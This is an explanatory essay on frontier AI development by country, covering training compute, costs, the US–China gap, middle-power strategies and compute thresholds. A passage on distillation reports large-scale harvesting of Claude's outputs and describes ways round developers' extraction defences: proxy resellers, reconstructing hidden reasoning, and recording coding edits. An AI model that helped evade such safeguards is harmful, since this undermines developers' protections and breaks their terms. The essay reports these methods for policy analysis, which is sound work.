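# How many countries can build frontier AI models, and whether more of them would widen access and freedom

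## Frontier models, the countries that build them, and the argument for more builders

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. General-purpose means that one model can draft a contract, repair software and explain a chemistry problem. Models lose the label as the field advances. OpenAI's GPT-4 led in 2023, but anyone can now download better models for free. Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier models. Many other governments have begun to fund domestic computing centres, data and models. Some politicians and researchers argue that if more countries could build frontier models, the rest of the world would have wider access to AI and depend less on a few companies and two governments.

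### How a model is made, and how people get to use it

A model consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes training in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, using less computing power and a good deal of human labour.

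Outsiders can also use one method from that later stage, fine-tuning, if they have the model's weights. They can train the model further on Icelandic or tax law, for example. Fine-tuning someone else's model is useful to a country, but it doesn't show that the country could make the original. "Builder" here means a developer that trains its own model from the start.

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The essay *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Writing a book costs the same however many people read it, but the cost of printing grows with the number of readers. Similarly, a country can run models without being able to train them. The comparison slightly understates the cost of inference, because newer "reasoning" models work through long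 intermediate steps before they answer, which makes each answer more expensive than it used to be.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it used. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, while 50,000 such chips running constantly would need a little over three weeks. Training compute doesn't directly measure a model's quality. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it labels this estimate speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released four months later, is less than a hundredth of that. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's capability index and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, with overlapping error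 ranges.

Once a model is trained, only those with its weights and enough machines can run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights and let users in through an app or an API, a channel through which other software sends requests. The developer sees the requests, sets the price and can cut off a user at any time. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, so users can run the model without the developer, on machines they own or rent. The developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, which is also a safety concern because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, malicious users can remove its safeguards much more easily than those of a closed model. Calling these models "open source" is usually inaccurate, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code.

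In late 2026 the best publicly available models are American. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scores 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The article also puts OpenAI, Google and Meta ahead of the Chinese developers. Part of the gap comes from a recent change in how the index is calculated. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the lag at six and a half months. In spring, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* described the gap between the two countries' top models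 as almost closed, but the autumn scores have made that judgement out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro does rank first among open-weight models.

### Developers, countries and decision-makers

In this subject, a pole is a country, or a group of countries acting together, with legal authority over at least one developer able to train frontier models. A field with two poles is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. In late 2026 the field is bipolar if China is counted, and has a single pole if only the very best model counts as frontier. Other ways of counting give other totals. Assigning a developer to a country also takes judgement. Epoch AI has listed the models of Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner, under both the United States and Britain in one dataset and under the United States alone in another.

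A middle power is a country with significant economic or technical weight but no frontier developer, such as Japan, Germany, South Korea or Canada. This use of the term follows *The Race Worth Winning*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper by the policy analysts Anton Leicht and Dean Ball. They stress that such countries have working industries and bureaucracies, and so have a lot to transform, but do not control whether or how AI gets built.

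People who want "more builders" may mean more developers, more countries with a developer, or more independent decision-makers, and an increase in one doesn't always mean an increase in the others. An independent decision-maker is someone who can supply a model to a user without anyone else being able to forbid it.

 That is a stricter test than it sounds, as two cases show.

Customers benefit considerably when a country has ten developers instead of one. The developers compete on price and quality, and if one fails or bans a user for its own reasons, nine remain. These private decisions matter because, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*, laboratories increasingly rival states in power and reach. But one government can give orders to all ten. In June 2026, a US order closed Anthropic's strongest models to foreign users, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy,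 2026) reports that officials appeared to strong-arm OpenAI into limiting its newest model.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year every developer has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off a foreign user for its own reasons, and every government has a 5 per cent chance of cutting foreigners off from everything its developers sell.

| Arrangement | Chance that the user loses every source |
|---|---|
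| One developer | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5% |
| Two developers, one government | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10² ≈ 6% |
| Ten developers, one government | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10¹⁰ ≈ 5% |
| Two developers, two governments | 0.145² ≈ 2.1% |

Adding a second developer lowers the risk a lot, but adding eight more hardly lowers it further, because the 5 per cent risk from the government remains however many developers there are. Two developers under different governments therefore lower the risk more than ten under the same one. This calculation leaves out open-weight models, which users who have already downloaded them can keep whatever the government does. It also assumes that events in the two countries are unrelated, which would not hold if the developers shared a supplier.

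Ten countries with one developer each would by definition be a multipolar field, even if all ten developers bought their chips from the same company. Real projects come fairly close to this in their hardware. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Washington think tank CNAS's index of 185 government-backed AI projects, finds that the American chip designer Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Japan's Noetra, a consortium developing models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that this leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction.

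The chip supplier, or the government that licenses its exports, has power over all ten countries, but that power works more slowly than a government's power over developers at home. An order to the owner of a closed model can stop the service overnight. If the supplier refuses to sell chips, a trained model can keep running on existing machines, and the developer is held back when it needs more or newer chips for its next model. The ten countries would keep what they had but fall behind the frontier together. Something like this may be happening to China, even though it has many developers. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

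One new developer can also add several decision-makers. If eight governments trained a model together and each took a copy of the weights, the world would gain one developer but eight governments that could each decide how to run that model. The essay on the OECD's site proposes roughly this arrangement, with countries sharing the cost of training and keeping inference separate.

Having more developers, in any country, helps protect users if one goes bankrupt or raises its prices. Protection against an export order depends on how many governments have jurisdiction over those developers. Protection against a chip embargo depends on how many chip suppliers there are, and national model projects do not add any.

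### The argument for more builders

The argument for more builders is that if more countries could build frontier models, users would have more sources to choose from, and that this would give more people access, make countries less dependent on any one company or government, and make people freer.

The three benefits at the end are separate. Access is whether someone can use a good model at a price they can afford. Dependence is how badly they would be hurt if the supplier refused to serve them. Freedom is what they may do with the model and what others may do to them with it. A country whose citizens all use an American chatbot has wide access but depends heavily on its American supplier. A government that built its own model and used it to watch its citizens would reduce the country's dependence without making them freer.

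The idea predates the current alarm. In December 2024, Boston Consulting Group wrote that a more multipolar supply would add complexity but also "critical optionality" (quoted in Semafor's *The global AI race is increasingly multipolar*, 2024). Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, has since forecast that the race may become multipolar and more fragmented, based on these trends: a boom in military and dual-use AI, closer ties between technology companies and governments, a general push for self-reliance, and doubts about whether investors will keep paying for frontier development.

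That forecast supports the argument less than the word "multipolar" suggests. Chatham House calls its conclusions speculative and accepts that the United States and China remain firmly in the lead at the frontier. It sees openings for smaller countries mostly in applying AI and spreading it through the economy. One way it thinks the market could become multipolar is if AI valuations fall and attention shifts to cheaper, open-source models. Such a market could have many more suppliers of AI products with still only two countries at the frontier.

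Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, gave the political version of the argument in *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026). He told the World Economic Forum that Canada was cooperating on AI with like-minded democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud-computing companies. This was one sentence in a speech about trade, defence and alliances, and Carney did not propose a model. But his broader reasoning carries over easily to AI. He argued that great powers now use economic ties as weapons, that a country negotiating alone with one of them negotiates from weakness, and that investing in resilience together costs less than each country building its own fortress.

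Others do want more countries to build models. The essay on the OECD's site describes the risk of exploitation for countries that rely on foreign AI and of weakness for those that hold back from AI, and it proposes joint development as a solution. According to Reed's notes to a podcast interview, Leicht thinks middle powers should band together and build their own frontier models.

Leicht has also written some of the best-known cases against building. Leicht and Ball (2026) advise middle powers to compete in putting AI to use in their governments and economies, a race they could win. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns against building one's own models "at all costs" and recommends import deals with several suppliers, backed by home-grown models below the frontier. The cases for and against building are easier to reconcile than they look, because a group of rich democracies can afford projects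 that would ruin any one of them. Brookings likewise holds that no middle power can match the United States or China across all of AI technology, and would focus on industrial systems. Another Chatham House paper suggests that the most coherent course for many middle powers is to align outright with one of the two superpowers, which seems inconsistent with Chatham House's forecast.

Few of these doubters deny that more sources would be good. Leicht wants redundant supply, and Brookings wants choice and bargaining power. But they doubt that building frontier models is an affordable way to get these things, so the disagreement is more about costs and alternatives than about values.

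The value of another builder depends largely on what Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment call the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top models are than the free or inexpensive ones a country could use instead. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. That lag may not matter to a translator, but it may matter a great deal to a bank whose attackers have the newer model. If the premium is small, a country without a developer can download something nearly as good, so one more builder adds little. If it is large, the leading country has the means and the motive to ration its best models, and another builder would be worth a lot. But a large premium is most likely when capability depends on enormous amounts of computing power, which is also when a new country would find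 it hardest to build frontier models.

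## What it takes to train a frontier model and to keep up

A country may want to train one strong model once, or it may want to stay at the frontier, which means continually replacing that model with new ones about as good as anybody else's. Renting the chips for the final training of a single strong model costs roughly $200 million, which many middle powers could afford. Staying at the frontier costs the leading companies tens of billions of dollars a year, and some of what they use is not for sale.

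### The price of one run

A short formula gives the number of chips that a training run needs:

chips = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. In a large cluster, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and engineers have to restart the run when hardware fails. Forty per cent is a reasonable working figure. Researchers usually measure computing capacity in Nvidia H100s, each of which performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed. To compare fleets, they convert newer, faster chips into "H100-equivalents".

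A training run of 10^26 operations completed in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100 chips, or 69 million chip-hours. This assumes that each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, so that it performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

The run would draw between 36 and 58 megawatts, depending on the estimate of power per chip. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give 130 to 180 megawatts for a cluster of 100,000 chips, or 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts each.

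Developers rarely publish the hourly prices they pay for chips, but a large customer's total bill allows a reasonable estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. That comes to between $1.70 and $2.00 per chip-hour, depending on how early in the year the new chips arrived. According to Epoch AI, prices then rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. A price of $2.25 to $2.65 seems about right, which puts the rent for the whole run at $160 million to $180 million.

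| Training compute | Chips for 90 days | Chip-hours | Power | Rent | Share of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 6.9 million | 4–6 MW | $16–18 million | 0.2% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 69 million | 36–58 MW | $160–180 million | 2% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 690 million | 360–580 MW | $1.6–1.8 billion | 19% |

According to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so at 40 per cent utilisation the run comes to between 2.6 and 2.9 × 10^25 operations. That puts GPT-4, the best model of early 2023, between the top two rows. Anyone could rent the chips to repeat the run for around $45 million.

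The scale in the bottom row is harder to reach than its price suggests. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer in 2025 that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time and needed them to serve customers and run experiments. The analyst said that tying up around half of them for three months would be "pretty irresponsible". By the end of that year, the same run would have taken about a fifth of the company's chips.

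A newcomer would probably pay more than OpenAI does, because it would be buying less computing power and at short notice. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for an entire xAI site of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. Even if all that money were for the first site, the price would be $5.70 per chip-hour, and a run of 10^26 operations would cost just under $400 million. Buying the hardware would cost even more. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying partly on a consultancy's estimates, put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so 32,000 chips would cost $1 billion to $1.6 billion, though the owner could use them again for the next run.

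A government could also use fewer chips and wait longer. With 8,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes a year and costs the same in rent. But the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. Woodward and Rogoyski cite 2024 research finding that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, when the run ended, a competitor could begin training an equally good model with about a third of the computing.

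### What a run of that size can produce

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an account of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家. At the rents above, the training compute for most of the 2026 models would have cost an outside customer less than $180 million per model.

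This is well below the usual projections. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the hardware and energy cost of the largest final runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that if this continues, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. His disclosure covers only one company, and "most" allows for some much larger runs. But Kaplan knows the real figures, which outside estimators have to infer, so his disclosure should count for more than the trend line.

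Woodward and Rogoyski say a newcomer to frontier training needs billions of dollars and gigawatt-scale power. That estimate is about right for keeping up year after year, but it is too high by a factor of ten or more for a single run at the scale Anthropic mostly uses.

Such modest runs are so productive mainly because training methods have improved. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. The term covers anything that gets more capability out of the same number of operations, such as a better model design, cleaner data or a better order of training.

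Reinforcement learning has made a particularly large difference. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Kaplan's post compares pretraining loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better, and it depends only on the first stage of training. The index tests the finished model. In the figures IT之家 reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also differ very little in loss, but score 130 and 140. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI enlarged the first stage, has a much lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137.

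Training a frontier model takes chips, which are affordable for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it also takes people who know how to use them. A government that had matched the number of chips used to train GPT-4.5 would have ended up with a worse model than o3.

Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent because developers need a lot of compute to find better methods. They train many small models, each with a different change, then test the few changes that help at a larger scale, where some stop working. The final run can be cheap because it uses only the changes that still work, and the developer has already spent heavily on the experiments that identified them.

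### Everything around the final run

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing makes it possible to put figures on the search. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* works out how the company divided its spending on computing:

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
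| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |

At the rents used above, $5.93 billion would pay for about 35 runs of 10^26 operations. Anthropic released far fewer models than that in six months, and most of those it released in 2026 were smaller. So most of the money must have gone on experiments, abandoned runs, reinforcement learning trials, and the company's own use of Claude, which has become substantial. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

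Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their compute. In the July week that the company measured, safety work took about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development, according to Business Today. There is no public breakdown between final runs, failed runs and experiments.

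OpenAI may divide its computing differently. Transformer cites a 2025 estimate that 44 per cent of it goes to inference. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, customers and researchers compete for the same machines, and Anthropic reports that customer demand exceeds its computing capacity. A national laboratory with no customers would avoid this problem at first, but would face it if its model were good enough for the population to use.

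A newcomer would need several runs' worth of computing to produce one model, though not 35, because a team that has never done this will make mistakes that experienced teams no longer make. If it used five times as much computing in total as its final run of 10^26, the rent would be about $850 million before salaries, an amount a rich country could afford once.

Keeping up is difficult because the leaders' bills keep growing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, about as much as it now spends in four days. OpenAI's spending is tripling every year from a higher starting point, and its president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

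The leaders do not yet hold most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent. Adding the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the five below half. These are tentative figures, since neither Google nor Meta reveals how it splits its chips between frontier models and the rest of its business. But 32,000 chips is about 0.2 per cent of the world's stock, so a shortage of chips in the world as a whole would not stop a country from doing a single run. (Who decides where the chips go is another question, and a later section takes it up.)

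Matching a leader's whole fleet of chips is harder. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. A country that set out in 2024 to match the fleet OpenAI had that year, and took two years to do it, would have finished with about a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at close to $40 billion, so OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $75 billion to build. The power supply and cooling take years to arrange.

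Besides chips, the leaders have experienced researchers, who are scarce and whom companies compete hard to hire. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hand-delivered soup to some researchers Meta wanted to hire and offered them enormous pay. According to cost modelling cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model. That roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with $6.8 billion going on computing and the remaining $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that countries starting from little could hire such a workforce at national scale.

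Developers now buy training data as well as collecting it. Reinforcement learning needs "environments", which are sets of tasks with an automatic way to score each attempt, such as a broken program with tests that pass once the model has fixed it. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, which their makers often sell to others months later at a much lower price. Latecomers can therefore save money by waiting, but they will always be training on older tasks.

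Keeping up also takes know-how that nobody publishes. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that revealing what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap.

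*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a mid-2026 article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, offers some evidence that money cannot replace such knowledge. It reports that only five companies had been able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model requires, and that three of them were not succeeding despite the spending. The article describes Meta's AI efforts as plagued by dysfunction and leadership changes, and says there is no obvious reason to expect a cutting-edge model from the company. That assessment has held up poorly, since Meta's best model now ranks ahead of every Chinese one, but Meta needed years and one of the world's largest chip fleets to get there. xAI built some of the world's biggest data centres and then rented an entire one to Anthropic, which suggests that it had more chips than good uses for them.

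Finally, a developer has to pay for its next model. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was half of what it spent on computing, so investors covered the difference. A year later its revenue had grown fourteenfold, and it kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. That money pays for research to produce the next model, which brings in more customers. But it isn't enough to cover the computing Anthropic has ordered. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion in compute deals over the coming decade and estimates that the five largest would cost $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at the pace of mid-2026. Anthropic cannot easily get out of most of these contracts, so it is betting that its revenue will keep growing.

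A government can provide the funding in place of investors and customers for a while. But it would have to approve a sum that multiplies every year, for a product most of its citizens could get from somebody else.

### Why falling costs do not bring a latecomer level

If better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every eight months, a model that matches today's frontier soon becomes cheap to train. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model which cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. They conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model.

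A country that catches up with the leader tends to fall behind again if it spends the same amount on training every year. AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective annually, so after a year the same budget buys 1.3 times as many operations. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, so after a year each operation achieves 2.8 times as much. Together, these gains multiply the country's "effective compute" by 1.3 × 2.8, or about 3.7. The leader benefits from the same methods, and if it also quadruples the computing it puts into its models, its effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 2.8, or about 11.

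Each year the country gets a much better model for its money but falls further behind the leader. After two years it has improved nearly fourteenfold, and the leader more than 120-fold. The country reaches the leader's first-year level ten months late and its second-year level 21 months late. Over the same two years, the cost of matching today's frontier falls from about $170 million to $13 million.

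Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to doubt one part of this. Anthropic's total computing has quadrupled each year, but its individual training runs evidently have not grown as fast, or they would be far above 10^26 by now. At the opposite extreme, the leader's final runs would never grow and all progress would come from better methods. The country could then carry out every run, and how far behind it was would depend entirely on how long new methods took to reach it. It would be level with the leader if the leader published everything at once, but a year behind if ideas took a year to leak out, however many chips it bought.

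The truth is somewhere between these two cases, and the second is in one way more discouraging for a newcomer. A government can, at least in principle, spend its way out of a shortage of chips. It can do much less about a shortage of ideas, except fund a research programme large enough to find them independently, which again requires enormous spending on experiments.

The leaders are also finding methods faster. Epoch AI calculated that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to the end of 2025 as in the two years before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This is one company's measurement on its own code, over less than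 a year, and the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 shows that loss is only a rough guide to what a finished model can do. But METR's study of Anthropic also found faster progress, using a different method.

According to thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also thought that most of Anthropic's acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. The estimated speed-up ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to tell by how much. If METR is right, the leaders' advantage helps them extend it. They do their research with stronger models than outsiders can use, because they often hold back their best ones for months before release. A newcomer would have to rely on models that the leaders sell or others give away.

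A limited chip supply or a deliberate slowdown could hold the leaders back. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing by taking a larger share of the world's computing. If the two together hold a fifth of it and continue to grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry does, and a latecomer with a steady budget would fall behind more slowly. Several executives at the leading companies now discuss a deliberate slowdown. In either case, a newcomer would still lack the leaders' unpublished methods.

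### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which Chinese developers have used extensively, is a cheaper way to follow the leading developers. It means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer writes many prompts, sends them to the stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves computing because the model learns from solutions the stronger model has already found, whereas in reinforcement learning it may have to make hundreds of attempts before one succeeds.

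The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up, ChinaTalk reports. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. (The calculation above, which uses elevenfold growth a year, gives nearly 14 months.) The measured gap is about seven months, and the institute attributes roughly 6.5 months of catching up to distillation. The evidence for that number is thin, and comes partly from experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek carried out with its own R1 model.

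ChinaTalk suspects that following closely is worth even more, and prefers to call it "drafting", after the way cyclists ride in another rider's slipstream. Besides distilling, a follower can buy older training environments at a discount, skip experiments the leader has already shown to fail, and pick up ideas from blog posts, parties and, in some cases, espionage.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories keep up simply by using fewer chips more efficiently. Laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, so they should find more efficient methods too, and the Chinese discoveries, some of them brilliant, also spread to American companies. This argument seems right but incomplete. Chinese companies also have many very good engineers, without whom neither distillation nor efficiency would have brought them within seven months of the frontier. A country starting from nothing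 should therefore not expect the same result from the same methods.

In February 2026, according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had harvested Claude's outputs in about 16 million exchanges. About 13 million of them came from one company, MiniMax, and focused on coding by agents. In September, Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

American developers have responded by hiding their models' full reasoning and using software to detect attempts at extraction. Anthropic reports early evidence that these measures have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90 to 99 per cent. At OpenAI, testers trying to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 per cent of the time and now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. It is hard to tell how long these measures will keep working. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies,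 and some also sell their customers' prompts and the answers. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In coding, users have to see a model's edits and commands to use them, so a distiller can record those, run tests to check the results, and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

Even when distillation works, it cannot teach a model to do tasks that the stronger model cannot do, because there are no good answers to learn from. A developer that relies on it can therefore come close to the frontier but needs other methods to move past it. Outsiders also cannot distil a model until its owner releases it. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new training material.

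A middle power could also lose access to an American developer's models if it harvested their outputs against the developer's wishes. This risk matters less to a Chinese company that Anthropic already refuses to serve. The middle power could instead distil from an open-weight model where the licence allows, and nobody would be able to stop it. But the best open-weight models are months behind the frontier, so the new model would start from behind too.

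## How many countries can build a frontier model

One, two or four countries have built frontier models, depending on which common test one applies. The United States passes every test, but China fails two because it has not trained a model with 10^26 operations and its best model is more than three months behind the world's best.

| Test | Countries that pass | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model with 10^25 operations | 4: United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | Mid-2025 |
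| Has trained a model with 10^26 operations | 1: United States | October 2026 |
| Best model is within three months of the world's best | 1: United States | End of 2025 |
| Best model is within a year of the world's best | 2: United States, China | End of 2025 |
| Has a model near the top of public rankings | 2: United States, China | Autumn 2026 |
| Has enough chips at home for a run of 10^26 | At least 2, with no firm count | 2026 |

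### Counting by training compute

The two compute lines come from laws. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. SB 53, a 2025 California law, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the European line, from 12 developers. Seven American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection AI) had 26 of the models, and three Chinese developers (ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Huawei) had four. France's Mistral AI had two, and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had one.

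Saudi Arabia's place is uncertain because Epoch AI puts Aramco's model only 10 per cent above the line and rates the estimate as low-precision. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates its model's compute from benchmark scores. On models whose true compute Epoch AI knows, this method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It would have put one of Alibaba's models at 1.5 × 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the line but could not rule out.

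The count at a fixed compute threshold can hardly fall, because a model stays on the list however old it gets. The 2025 list still included Inflection AI, though most of its staff had left for Microsoft the year before. Renting the chips for a run of 10^25 now costs less than $20 million, which means many more governments could join the list with a model that nobody would call frontier. Some charts use a lower threshold. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* starts at 10^23, which corresponds to training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

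Only the United States has produced models above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first. ChinaTalk (2026) reports that, on Epoch AI's estimates, no released Chinese model had crossed the threshold by 20 October 2026, and that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. A strict test would therefore group China with countries that have never trained a model.

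It would also leave out some of the best American models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, it scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Grok 4, which had used more than seven times as many operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the line too.

Better training methods explain much of this. Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about as many as the largest Chinese runs two years later. It scored 128 on the index. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145 with an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

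Many Chinese models also take less compute to train because of their design. They are "mixtures of experts", which have many parameters (weights) but use only a small fraction of them at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each fragment of text, and idle parameters add almost nothing. One of Alibaba's models has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Training it on the same text with every parameter active would have taken about 5 × 10^25. A model of this kind is worse than one that uses all its parameters, but much better than its training compute suggests.

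A threshold that moves with the field would not become outdated as a fixed one does. In its projections, Epoch AI counts a model as near the largest training run if it used more than a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the reference, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 would exceed it, but still no Chinese model would.

Compute thresholds are useful to regulators because a developer can work out whether a model will exceed the threshold before training it, when its capabilities can't yet be tested. But they are a poor way to count who is at the frontier, because they measure how much compute went into a model rather than how capable it is.

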